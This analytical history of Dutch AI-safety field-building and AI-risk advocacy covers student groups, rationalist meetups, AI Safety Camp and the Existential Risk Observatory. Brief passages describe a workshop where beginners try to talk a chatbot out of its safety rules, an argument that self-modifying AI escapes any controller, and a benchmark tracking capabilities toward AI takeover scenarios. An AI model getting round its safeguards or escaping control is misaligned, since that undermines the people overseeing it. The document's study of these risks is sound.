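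### An evening with OpenAI

The Dutch groups' largest joint activity was a question-and-answer session on 27 September 2023, which Donders took the lead in organising. Three OpenAI researchers, Jeff Wu, Rosie Campbell and Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke by video link to audiences in several cities. After a 15-minute introduction to AI safety, the researchers talked for half an hour and answered questions for an hour. A closing talk covered what the audience could do.

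*Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023), a post about the national meetings that began that autumn, reports that more than 1,500 people attended a live Q&A with OpenAI. It names Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen as the venues. But Leiden University's *Live Q&A with OpenAI* (2023) also advertised the event at its campus in The Hague, and AI Safety Initiative Groningen's *Live Online Talk + Q&A with OpenAI* lists groups in Tilburg, Maastricht and Utrecht as partners. People in Amsterdam could watch online, so the total may include online viewers, though the audience was large either way.

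The University of Amsterdam's *Engage with OpenAI Experts* (2023), an invitation to an event that the ELLIS unit supported, said humanity's survival was at stake. The organisers told students that experts no longer saw the collapse of civilisation, or even extinction, as fringe possibilities. The invitation referred readers who wanted to know more to 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers service.

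The evening was partly advocacy, since it warned a large audience about extinction, and partly recruitment. It differed from a PauseAI protest mainly in what the student groups asked people to do next. PauseAI wanted companies like OpenAI to stop, while the student groups had invited OpenAI's staff as experts and presented them as the people "building the future".

Donders later became more worried about OpenAI. In a comment on the EA Forum, he counted seven safety-focused people, including Kokotajlo, who had left the company since its board crisis in late 2023. He suggested guaranteeing the legal costs of former staff who broke their non-disclosure agreements, but said he had no idea how sensible this was.

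The event came too late to explain why either campaign began, though it could have sent people to them afterwards.

### The November 2023 survey

HenningB and James Herbert, EAN's co-director, also asked the local organisers how many people had attended their activities. The answers are the best figures for the groups' size at the time.

| City | Completed AISF | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
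| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

Delft accounts for three quarters of the hackathon attendance. The national totals are too low because they leave out Eindhoven, which taught AISF and hosted hackathons but has no figures.

The figures could also be too high. Someone who took both a technical and a governance course might count as two completions, and a student in Delft could have attended several hackathons. The groups had also been running for different lengths of time. Amsterdam's 20 completions are a little odd, because AISA was only two months old and the course lasts about eight weeks. Some of these people probably took it before the group had a name.

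The figures also don't include people who began the course but didn't finish. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* (2025), an invitation to local groups to run a shared course, reports that 63 per cent of earlier participants finished. At the same rate, about 257 people would have started the course in the Dutch groups and 95 would have dropped out. Some of them may have lost interest, and others may have been convinced partway through and left to act on their concerns about AI.

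The survey doesn't cover what graduates did after the course, which matters most here. The eight evenings might have changed a student's career, or they might only have been interesting. Even a list of graduates' careers wouldn't show the course's effect without a comparison group, which EAN's evaluation also lacked.

### The coordination forum

Herbert and HenningB collected these figures for an experiment. They write that contact between the Dutch groups was mostly "sporadic and informal" until the autumn of 2023. They decided to bring everyone together regularly for two quarters and then judge whether it had been useful.

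Student and research groups from Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht took part, as did the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), ERO and PauseAI. Each group sent one or two people. ENAIS had just received money for part-time salaries and was starting several field-building projects. Independent researchers and AI policy organisations were missing.

The post calls the participants "EA-adjacent groups". This is weak evidence that ERO and PauseAI were close to effective altruism, since the person who wrote it ran the national effective altruist organisation and would naturally see the field from that perspective. The remark about sporadic contact is more informative. If the student groups had produced the two campaigns, student organisers would probably have been in closer touch with the campaigns before a third party called a meeting.

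The organisers named ten bottlenecks. Four were organisational: the groups had no shared theory of how their work would help, coordinated poorly, did not pass on opportunities to each other and lacked people to run things. Four more concerned students who had finished the course and found few academics to supervise them, few practical projects, few jobs and no obvious next step. The last two were that there was too little activism and public awareness, and that catastrophic risk was "a taboo topic in the media".

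The post doesn't record who raised which point. ERO or PauseAI probably raised the last two, as both had been trying to get the subject into the press, but a student organiser could have made the same complaint. The discussion at least shows that field-builders and campaigners could talk about activism together without treating it as an embarrassment, a clear change from the caution of 2017.

They then voted for three objectives:

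- by the end of March 2024, a strategy for approaching established academics;
- by the end of June 2024, trials of three activities for people who had finished AISF, such as a mentorship programme;
- by the same date, one national event with at least 200 people.

HenningB and Herbert call the third objective a "national advocacy event" in their post's summary, but only a national event in the list of objectives. The list was provisional, and the omission of "advocacy" may have been careless editing. It would also be a natural compromise between people who wanted a demonstration and people who wanted a conference.

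Small working groups were supposed to carry out the plans, but after the second meeting the organisers realised that nobody had time to participate seriously. Many of the AI safety groups ran on volunteers who were busy with teaching and exams. HenningB and Herbert therefore expected the forum to be only for sharing news and discussing problems.

PauseAI and ERO left with contacts in every large student group who could help them find a speaker or an audience, but without a joint campaign. They were frank that this was a modest result. PauseAI had already organised several protests by then without a forum to coordinate them.

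### From AIS Netherlands to Safe AI Netherlands

Because volunteers had no time, ENAIS and several Dutch organisers began looking for a paid founding director for a new body, AIS Netherlands. The director would work 20 to 40 hours a week, with a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000. No funder had yet agreed to support the position, and applicants might have to raise the money themselves.

Seven people put their names to the search for the new director. Among them were Gergő Gáspár, the director of ENAIS, Herbert for EAN, Donders, a community manager from BlueDot Impact, the founder of an AI governance group in Rotterdam, and Otto Barten, the director of ERO. Nobody signed for PauseAI, and it wasn't among the organisations named as partners for the new director, though ERO was. The list of partners was open-ended, so PauseAI's absence from it may not mean much, but it is consistent with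 the groups' different methods, since ERO holds debates and PauseAI protests outside offices.

The plans left little room for campaigning. Organisers wanted the director to train people, advise them on careers and introduce them to each other. They planned to measure success by how many people won research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety jobs, and by the number of new connections and policy fellows. Press coverage was not among the measures, but ERO's director still signed. He may have thought that the country needed field-building as well as campaigns.

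The Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS) launched in Amsterdam in 2025, at an evening event it organised with BlueDot Impact and EAN. The event included a guest speaker on geopolitics and time for people to meet. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam* lists 37 registrations. The event brought together people in or near the field, and BlueDot recommended that newcomers take a free course first.

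There is little public trace of what DNAIS has done since. By 2026, Alexander Müller, who had worked on neuroscience and AI safety in the Groningen group, was directing Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), which he calls "the national AI safety organization". It has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. It is unclear whether SAIN grew out of DNAIS, replaced it or started separately.

SAIN's activities continue those of the student groups. In SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Technical Course*, 18 people registered for a lecture on linear probes, simple tools for reading information from inside a model. Participants who want a certificate must complete programming exercises and attend in person. The group's *AI Safety Workshop* (2026) on 1 September invited beginners with no technical knowledge to try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. One listing showed three attendees, although others may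 have registered elsewhere. The organisers planned to end the workshop by pointing participants to further courses, conferences, fellowships and "research and policy careers".

### Where the graduates went

No one has published a count of Dutch AISF graduates who went into advocacy, research or policy. The documented careers are those of organisers, who are easier to trace than participants and were probably more committed from the start.

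Most of them went into research or stayed in field-building. Bartak moved from running the Delft group to technical research. In 2023, Wehner wanted to do research on making AI safer but had not yet made a career of it. Müller leads SAIN while doing a master's degree and studies whether AI agents comply with EU law. Of AISA's current leaders, Ana Paula Castillo, the co-director for communication, comes closest to being a campaigner. She has a background in marketing, wants to mobilise communities and rejects the idea that the course of AI is inevitable.

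Donders went into policy, and Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders* describes him as working to prepare the Dutch government for advanced AI and to establish a Dutch AI Security Institute. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reports that prime minister Rob Jetten also wants the Netherlands to have an AI safety institute, as other European countries do. These may well be the same institute, since Dutch *veiligheid* means both safety and security. In November, the government was still looking into whether to create one, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026).

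An Open Philanthropy grant paid for a student, Donders, to spend a gap year organising, and Donders went on to work on AI policy. Both facts are well documented, but any link between the grant and Prime Minister Jetten's support for an institute is a guess. Jetten could see the example of other countries and could have reached the same view without hearing of Donders. His support also resulted from policy work, which may have involved talking to officials and not to the public.

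None of these careers led to a job at ERO or PauseAI, as one would expect when the groups' courses, grants and careers advice all steered people towards research and policy. But half a dozen organisers are too few to represent 162 graduates. The groups' websites name the people who stayed to run them, so someone who finished the course in Utrecht, joined a protest and never came back would not be listed.

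Even a few such people could have mattered. If 5 per cent of the graduates had taken up campaigning, to use an invented figure, there would have been eight of them, a large number of new volunteers for a six-month-old campaign.

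## Rationalist meetups, AI Safety Camp and Remmelt Ellen

EAN's Meetup page has the address "LWEANL", short for LessWrong, Effective Altruism and the Netherlands. It began in 2014 as the page of a joint group of rationalists and effective altruists, almost three years before EAN became a charity. Remmelt Ellen, who co-founded the charity, later left effective altruism and now coordinates projects on stopping or pausing AI.

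### The joint group in Utrecht

Seven people came to what was probably the first LessWrong meetup in Amsterdam, in a Starbucks next to the central station. The organiser's notice, *Meetup : Amsterdam*, gives no year, but the meetup was on a Saturday the 23rd and the next one was due in December, which fits November 2013.

The group moved to Utrecht, where effective altruism soon became its main topic. At one early meetup, the topics included whether attendees could create an effective altruist community in the Netherlands. By March 2014 the members had decided to meet every two weeks and had set up a Meetup page called "Lesswrong/Effective Altruism Nederland", then at the address Less-Wrong-Nederland. On 22 March they discussed Peter Singer's 1972 essay, according to *Meetup : Utrecht* (2014). In April they talked about careers, with 80,000 Hours as the suggested reading. The organiser described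 the group as "rather young and informal". In May the topic was GiveWell, and the Meetup page's address had changed to LWEANL.

EAN took over this page rather than starting a new one. In January 2015 LessWrong announced a meetup at LWEANL, and Meetup now lists that meetup's event number as *What is effective altruism?*, an event by Effective Altruism in the Netherlands. Two months later the organisers were advertising the Utrecht meetups without LessWrong in the title, as in *Meetup : Effective Altruism Netherlands* (2015). Effective Altruism Netherlands now describes the page as a platform for effective altruist organisers and does not mention LessWrong.

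Dutch effective altruism therefore has rationalist roots. But the group's notices didn't list AI as a topic; they advertised charity, careers, politics and criticism of effective altruism. Members may well have discussed AI informally, but the notices are weak evidence that the group spread concern about it.

### Rationalists on their own

A separate LessWrong group was meeting in Amsterdam by November 2016, when *New LW Meetup* (2016) listed the city among places where meetups were new or had resumed after more than a year. By August 2017 Amsterdam had two rationalist groups, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong meetups (deprecated)*. LessWrong readers met in a café every second Sunday, and readers of Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex (later replaced by Astral Codex Ten) met monthly. The wiki separately listed nine effective altruist groups, of which only the one at University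 College Roosevelt was also a rationality group. Most of the nine had probably lapsed by the end of 2021, when EAN counted two groups in the country.

The rationalist groups seem to have lapsed too. In *July Meet Up*, Shoshannah Tekofsky (2022) announced a gathering in a Utrecht park as the start of "an attempt to revive the scene in NL". More than 30 people had joined her Discord server within two weeks of its opening, but only two signed up for the park. In *ACX Meetup*, Vandenberghe (2022) announced an Astral Codex Ten meetup in Amsterdam for that September, and 23 people said they were going and six said maybe.

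Tekofsky, Pierre Vandenberghe and two others ran a national group, Rationality - NL, which aimed for one event a month. It listed nine between July 2022 and February 2024, including a winter solstice celebration in Amsterdam and a social in Utrecht. It held more than that, because the organisers announced some events only on Discord and left Astral Codex Ten meetups off the list. The last event was a discussion in Zwolle, for which Tekofsky had three acceptances. The attendance figures are all sign-ups, and organisers rarely recorded how many people turned up, so the usual size of a meetup is uncertain.

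Tekofsky found a bigger audience among effective altruists. She taught 16 workshops in a year on subjects such as productivity, disagreement and groupthink, while an EAN co-director handled the logistics. By her count, 119 people attended, on average twice each. The rationalist community had few institutions of its own, and effective altruists provided a grant and a room as well as the audience.

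Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed gatherings in Amsterdam and Eindhoven. It listed four in Switzerland, which has about half the population. These listings don't suggest that the Netherlands had an unusually large rationalist scene that might explain its AI-risk campaigns.

It is also hard to show that the campaigners attended these meetups. Rationality - NL held its Utrecht social in March 2023, two months before Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the same city, but no public guest list links the two events. Neither he nor Otto Barten appears by name among the sign-ups for the large Amsterdam meetup of 2022, although several people signed up under a pseudonym or only a first name.

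### How AI Safety Camp works

Ellen began building the effective altruist movement in 2015. In 2017, while running EAN, he was finishing a degree project on multi-agent systems and, as he and Hoeijmakers wrote, hoped that any paid work would also develop his AI safety research skills. In 2018 he helped launch AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research projects.

The organisers invite people to propose projects, and each organiser can accept proposals independently. Those whose proposals are accepted become research leads, others apply to join their teams, and the organisers then leave the teams largely alone. Early editions were held in person, including one in a Spanish hotel. The fourth moved online when Covid struck, and the 2026 edition was also virtual. Participants can therefore live anywhere, and the camp's main link to the Netherlands is that Ellen helped to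 found it.

Ellen reports that the tenth edition cost $189,000. Salaries for three organisers came to $110,000, and stipends for research leads and low-income participants came to $76,000. The camp's income has been unpredictable. In 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, and $35,000 from another funder, but in other years the organisers worked with very little money.

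Since late 2023 they have also appealed to the public on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. Ellen's account there shows about $68,000 for the tenth edition, $45,000 for the eleventh and $40,000 for the twelfth. The $68,000 would have covered a little over a third of the tenth edition's costs. Almost all of the money for the twelfth came from a single gift of $40,000, so the camp's crowdfunding can depend heavily on one donor. Ellen, who posts on the EA Forum as Remmelt, titled an appeal in January 2025 "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'".

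### The argument that AI cannot be controlled

Many people who want to slow AI down think researchers could make it safe with enough time. Ellen thinks no amount of time would be enough to do this for machinery that runs without human workers and keeps modifying and reproducing itself.

His argument starts with the huge number of information-processing parts in such a system. As the parts change and copy themselves, some variants will affect their surroundings in ways that help them persist and spread, so evolution will act on the machinery. To keep people safe, a control system has to detect the harmful effects, predict where they lead and correct them. A more intelligent system has more parts to do this with, but the number of ways the parts can interact with each other and with the world grows faster than the number of parts. For example, a hundredfold increase in parts, from 10 to 1,000,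 increases the number of pairs about 11,000-fold, from 45 to 499,500. Ellen concludes that the controller can never cover all the effects that evolution can select from, and that some of those it misses will eventually build up to something lethal.

Critics mainly object that a superintelligent system would be powerful enough to suppress any evolutionary pressure that threatened its goals. Ellen considers this an assumption that people in the field seldom examine. But the objection has some force, because a controller doesn't need to foresee every interaction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without tracking individual air molecules. Even if Ellen's inequality holds, the effects that escape the controller may be harmless, or slow enough to catch later. A defender of Ellen's argument could answer that a thermostat regulates one known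 quantity, whereas an AI controller would have to protect everything that human life depends on. The inequality alone doesn't settle which side is right.

A precise mathematical version would make the disagreement easier to resolve. In November 2024 Ellen proposed a project to formalise a toy model of the argument, and the researcher Anders Sandberg and two mathematicians took it up at the camp.

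Ellen also makes a more modest case that does not depend on anything in the previous three paragraphs. He argues that even someone who expects researchers to solve the problem eventually should want to give them more time, and that cooperation with other groups in society could slow the companies down.

### Why some funders held back

The camp's funding appeal for its eleventh edition, in the winter of 2024–25, started a public argument. One potential funder called the idea of stopping AI reasonable but would not pay for the camp because Ellen was helping to lead it. The funder found Ellen's argument about control incomprehensible and thought he asserted it too confidently. The funder also believed that recent camps had become worse and that Ellen's role made people hesitant to take part.

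A fellow organiser replied that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that research leads ran their projects with little interference anyway. A former participant had debated the control argument with Ellen at length and still thought it wrong, but considered the camps very good and was inclined to support them again. Ellen complained that his critics judged the argument without identifying the faulty step. They answered that people had already spent many hours trying to explain it to him.

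Nobody in the exchange compared the results of earlier and later camps, so both the claim of decline and the defence rest on impressions. The organiser's point about project selection is more specific and suggests that Ellen's theory had little effect on most teams.

On Manifund, a donor objected that talk of stopping or pausing AI is politically polarising, and added that getting advanced AI earlier might be good. Ellen replied that slowing development would help safety researchers and need not divide anyone. He pointed out that the camp had hosted about five stop or pause projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and about five times as many projects of other kinds. Withholding money because of the stop and pause projects would therefore mostly have affected technical research.

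Ellen himself volunteered a reason not to donate. Some former participants had gone to work for OpenAI and DeepMind, and he feared that shallow safety research helped such companies make dangerous products look safe.

### Lawsuits, Stop AI and PauseAI

By 2023 Ellen was looking for ways to restrict AI companies directly. He asked for money on Manifund to prepare lawsuits over harms he thought were already illegal, including the use of people's work as training data without permission. He hoped to work with artists, writers and data workers, and criticised people worried about extinction for sticking to "their own intellectual nerdy circles". One prospective funder said they would much rather pay him to lead a protest march. His account shows no donations to the lawsuit project.

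Ellen has also publicised Stop AI, an American protest group whose methods go further than PauseAI's. In October 2024 he posted "Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI" on the EA Forum, where readers' votes gave it a final score of minus 19. His "Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI", posted there in March of that year, scored 55. Effective altruists on the forum were evidently willing to read about legal action against OpenAI, but many disliked either the blockade or his case for it.

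On LessWrong, where he also posts as Remmelt, he drew attention to hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind in September 2025. That December he shared a journalist's inquiry into a core organiser who had broken his commitment to nonviolence and left Stop AI. Ellen himself has called for nonviolent action.

Stop AI and PauseAI are separate organisations, and Ellen's support for one is not evidence about the other. His documented links to PauseAI are weaker. He made a small donation towards its volunteers' stipends and wrote that he trusted Meindertsma and a few of its other organisers.

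### What Ellen took with him

Ellen first worked as an organiser in effective altruism, and he moved into AI safety during his years there. His conclusion that AI companies must be stopped did not come from the movement. He recalls more than a hundred conversations about his concerns with effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists, who then carried on as before. He objected in particular that the community had helped the companies it feared, with Open Philanthropy granting OpenAI $30 million and 80,000 Hours advising engineers to work there.

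Ellen said he no longer counted himself an effective altruist because of risky projects led by a small core of people, a philosophy more concerned with consequences than with letting people choose together, and a culture that tried to convert others without listening to them. These views contrasted sharply with his selective strategy for EAN in 2017.

Ellen left the movement but still posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and he still has access to some money from funders close to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, offered to match donations to the camp's twelfth edition. The camp passes some of this money on to people who want to stop AI. If projects to stop or pause AI received stipends in proportion to their number, their share in the tenth edition was about $13,000, enough to help a few people work on a project for some months.

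Ellen's path to the lawsuit proposal of 2023 began in 2015 and involved a break with most of the people he had worked with. Barten had already started ERO by the time of the proposal. The camp's stop and pause projects of 2024 and 2025 also came after PauseAI's first protests, so they could have supplied the Dutch campaigns with research or recruits but could not have started them.

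## The Existential Risk Observatory

Before Otto Barten started ERO, he worked on the energy transition. He studied theoretical physics in Groningen and sustainable energy technology in Delft, helped build wind turbines, and founded a company that charged electric cars when solar and wind power were plentiful. He was also an activist in Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement.

Barten said in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, that he changed direction after a lecture by Anders Sandberg. Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group in Oxford. Barten had never asked himself how long humanity might last, which he later found absurd. He also cited estimates by Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the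 next hundred years at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. These are one philosopher's judgements, but Barten found them realistic. By 2020 he doubted that his company had a point, because smart charging needed about ten years to reach a large scale, and by then human-level AI might have made the work trivial or killed everyone.

Barten had been writing on LessWrong as otto.barten since December 2019, when he asked for people from outside AI to work on its risks. In October 2020 he asked readers to comment on research proposals for an application to FHI. A month later, two and a half years before PauseAI existed, he asked whether the world should postpone human-level AI until it was safe. He therefore encountered the argument about AI through an institute, a philosopher and a website that all belonged to the effective altruist and rationalist networks, while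 his campaigning experience came from the climate movement.

### An introduction to effective altruists

On 12 August 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself on the EA Forum. It believed it had "significant overlap" with effective altruism and wanted to cooperate wherever possible. It was funding itself but would accept grants once it was ready to expand. It had started in the Netherlands "for personal network reasons" and hoped to copy the method elsewhere if it worked.

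In early 2022, ERO rated six countries on how much they needed more awareness and how well ERO could work there. It rated the Netherlands relatively low on need but relatively high on capacity, because its staff knew the language, the press and the people. The United States scored high on need and medium on capacity, and ERO chose to work in both countries. The ratings support the reason ERO gave in 2021 for starting in the Netherlands, which was that Barten had contacts there.

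ERO reasoned that because few people had heard of existential risk, wider awareness would bring more talent, funding and institutes to the problem, give it higher priority, and make the people working on it more diverse. It shared many of these goals with field-building groups, but pursued them through national newspapers rather than student courses. It preferred newspapers to social media because they left room for a careful message and lent it credibility.

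Some effective altruists feared that publicity would cause panic, depression or passivity, politicise the subject, or crowd out other problems. ERO replied that *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* had already covered existential risk, and that it had found little sign of such effects in reactions on social media. This evidence is thin, because people depressed by an article may not post about it, and hundreds of articles might make the subject party-political even if a few would do no harm.

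*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* later provided better evidence on crowding out. It reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines did not draw attention away from present harms, although reading headlines in an experiment involves much less exposure than years of campaigning.

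The other fear was that publicity would spread dangerous information. ERO said it had discussed its plans at length with leading existential risk organisations, would write in the style they already used, and would leave out technical details. Leaving out such details matters much more for engineered pandemics, where one might help an attacker, than for an op-ed about AI.

### Two op-eds and a rise of 29 per cent

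ERO set a target of at least 25 per cent more articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by the end of March 2022. It found academics willing to write with it, hired a freelance press officer with journalism experience, and sent op-eds to newspapers until some accepted them.

By ERO's count, national print media published seven articles about existential risk and AI in 2021 without its help. ERO added two, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam daily *Het Parool*. ERO announced that it had met its target because its two articles equalled 29 per cent of the other seven.

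With a base of seven articles, publishing two op-eds was enough to meet the target, while publishing one would have been a rise of 14 per cent and missed it. If the count had covered more outlets and found 20 articles, the same two op-eds would have been a rise of 10 per cent. The numbers are also too small to show a trend. If Dutch newspapers averaged seven such articles a year, chance alone would produce nine or more in about 27 per cent of years.

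Counting its own op-eds is a bigger problem, because ERO wanted to influence the public debate, and its two articles would count even if nobody responded to them. The number of articles other people wrote afterwards would be a better measure. In 2022, ERO reported that a leading columnist had written about existential risk from AI and that another journalist was planning a major article and had proposed a public debate. ERO may well have prompted some of this, but it gave no new count.

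The measure itself also caused some confusion. In *Internship Final Report*, an account of her months at ERO in 2021, Fleurbaay wrote that ERO planned to measure its success by the rise in web searches for "existential risk" and its Dutch equivalent. She also recalled a meeting about ERO's audience that ended with several kinds of message but no chosen audience. ERO was very new and seems to have settled on its method as it went along.

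### How many readers changed their minds

ERO also estimated how many people its op-eds could reach. The two newspapers claimed a combined readership of about 1.2 million, including 540,000 print readers. ERO calculated that the combined figure was equal to 12 per cent of the Dutch population aged 20 to 65. It cited research in which 15 to 20 per cent of readers changed their opinion after reading an op-ed, and about half of those changes lasted. At those rates, two articles reaching 1.2 million people would produce 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion.

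But the research concerns people who read an op-ed, and most people who open a newspaper skip most of it. If, hypothetically, one in ten saw the article, the total would fall to between 9,000 and 12,000. The 12 per cent is also too high, because the 1.2 million readers include people over 65, while the population ERO compared them with does not. Even 9,000 people would be a good result for a self-funded group with a handful of staff, so ERO did not need the larger number.

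After about four years, Barten used the same method to make a much larger estimate, that ERO's media work had persuaded 1.8 million people in all. He used an average lasting "conversion rate" of 22 per cent, which implies about 8 million readings or viewings. Barten acknowledged that his audience figures came mostly from circulation and might be too high.

### The Georgiadis study

The conversion rate came from ERO's own surveys. Alexia Georgiadis ran the first, and Barten, who posts on the EA Forum as Otto, summarised it in *Paper Summary* (2023). Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds paid survey participants, and divided them into ten surveys of 50, each testing one media item. The items were three videos, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning and one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and seven articles, three of them from Dutch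 newspapers.

Participants answered questions before and after reading or watching the item. Georgiadis used two measures. For the first, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, and Georgiadis counted a success if AI rose in the ranking or appeared for the first time. For the second, they estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction in that time.

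| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Participants who ranked AI higher or newly named it, average | 40% |
| The same, least and most effective item | 26% and 64% |
| Average probability of extinction from AI, before | 13.5% |
| The same, after | 20.3% |
| Extra effect of videos over articles | 4.8 points |
| Extra effect on women over men | 4.3 points |

The differences between items are probably real. If all ten had worked equally well, the gap between the best and the worst with samples of 50 would typically be about 21 percentage points, but it was 38. Georgiadis also found broad support for government regulation among participants whose awareness had risen, and no increase in support for military involvement in AI.

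Georgiadis had no control group, however, and asked the same questions twice, minutes apart. Participants may have mentioned AI because they had just read about it, or because they guessed which answer the researcher hoped for. She did not measure how long the effect lasted, so the claim that about half of it persists is based on earlier research on other subjects.

In the comments under Otto's summary, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Vasco Grilo pointed out that the method as described treated a fall in the estimated probability as no effect. Barten replied that the full paper also compared average changes. The study is decent evidence that people notice the argument when someone shows it to them. It can't show how many newspaper readers would have noticed it, or remembered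 it a month later.

*AI X-risk in the News*, a follow-up from May 2023, tested newer items and examined whether their length and readers' trust in the source made a difference. A companion post covered support for a moratorium on AI.

### Awareness and what people do with it

In December 2022 ERO began asking Prolific users to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware, but did not count "technology" because it was too vague. The test is strict because people have to think of AI unprompted.

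According to Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory's early results showed that about 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents were aware of existential risk from AI. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* reports that the American figure later rose to 15 per cent and the Dutch and British figures reached 19 per cent. The Observatory's *24 of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the American figure at 24 per cent, from a sample of 300, and the title of its 2026 update gives 34 per cent.

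ERO can take little credit for this. The first survey came a month after ChatGPT's release, and AI was constantly in the news over the next three years. American awareness grew about fivefold, although ERO had little there beyond a few op-eds. The early Dutch lead of four points is consistent with the Dutch op-eds having worked, but it may only reflect differences between Prolific users in the two countries.

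Awareness may also lead to less action than ERO's theory requires. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of connection to their own lives. If they are right, ERO's surveys could show rising awareness while few people act. However, ERO's original aims partly concerned experts and funders, and a rich donor or a minister who takes the risk seriously can matter more than thousands of people who take no action.

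### Debates, summits and TIME

ERO's second method was to bring experts, journalists and politicians together. It held its first conference online in October 2021, with speakers from Harvard, the University of Groningen and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as well as the head of a climate organisation and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. Fleurbaay invited the speakers and the audience by personal email, because Barten wanted influential people watching. By 2022 ERO had concluded that opinion leaders learn about the subject mostly in conversation, and it held drinks where they could meet journalists and effective altruists.

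Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it* announces a debate in Amsterdam, held after PauseAI's protests in Brussels and London and livestreamed on ERO's YouTube channel. The speakers included PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, FLI's policy director Mark Brakel, and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66. Dekker-Abdulaziz had recently filed a motion for more AI safety research, which parliament accepted unanimously. ERO had recommended such research in op-eds in 2022. She may have got the idea from those op-eds, from FLI or from the general alarm after ChatGPT, but nothing on record shows which.

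Abroad, ERO timed its events around the international AI summits. It announced talks with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, and with Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. By November 2024 it had held four debates with speakers of similar standing, and Barten said the debates had helped steer the summits towards existential risk. He offered no evidence, and the British government had put the subject on the Bletchley agenda without ERO's involvement.

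Barten reached his largest foreign audience through TIME. The magazine's author page, *Otto Barten*, lists four articles between February 2023 and November 2024, one of them written with Meindertsma. The first warned that AI might become uncontrollable, the next two argued for a pause, and the last proposed a treaty. TIME headlined the last one "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem". Barten changed the title when he reposted the article, explaining that the original title came from TIME and that he had only sketched the outline of a solution.

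### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Barten's proposed treaty would require a pause only if a model failed safety tests. Many campaigners want governments to agree not to build dangerous AI at all, while AI companies prefer to promise that they will test their models and hold back any that prove too dangerous. The treaty would make such tests part of a binding agreement between governments.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, set out how this would work:

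1. Government AI safety institutes set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Models below it are exempt.
2. Above it, the institutes test the model during development, with some access to its inner workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the state where the developer works must make it pause.
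5. Governments check on each other by tracking chips, requiring cloud companies to report large customers, monitoring energy use and inspecting data centres.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would be effective only if the United States and China both took part. Unlike several earlier proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues do not set a threshold. The proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, with PauseAI's at the top. A lower threshold would cover far more models, so the treaty's effect depends largely on where the threshold is set.

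The tests are an even harder problem. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive, and it quotes Britain's institute as saying that the tests cannot certify a system as safe. It is also ambiguous about what should happen when the results are unclear. One sentence says the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which would stop a doubtful model, but the next says development pauses if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the same model continue. Doubtful cases could be the most common while the tests are immature, so the first reading would bring the treaty much closer to what PauseAI wants.

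Barten conceded in the podcast that relations between the United States and China made agreement difficult. He expected opinion to shift as AI systems became visibly more capable, and pointed out that European rules already required companies to do some of what he proposed. That May he argued in the *South China Morning Post* for linking a treaty to trade talks between the United States and China.

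### Research in 2026

ERO did more research over time. In January 2026, it and PauseAI launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks nine dangerous capabilities and combines them into four takeover scenarios. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) presented the site as a way to ground these scenarios in data.

One of its scales set 100 per cent at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Thomas Kwa replied that the research organisation METR did not consider eight hours enough for a takeover, and that its working lower bound was 40 hours. Within a week the website had switched to 40, which cut every score on that scale to a fifth of its previous value. The team handled the criticism well, but a score that can change so much in a week is a poor guide to how close a takeover is, and Barten himself said that nobody knows where the danger line is.

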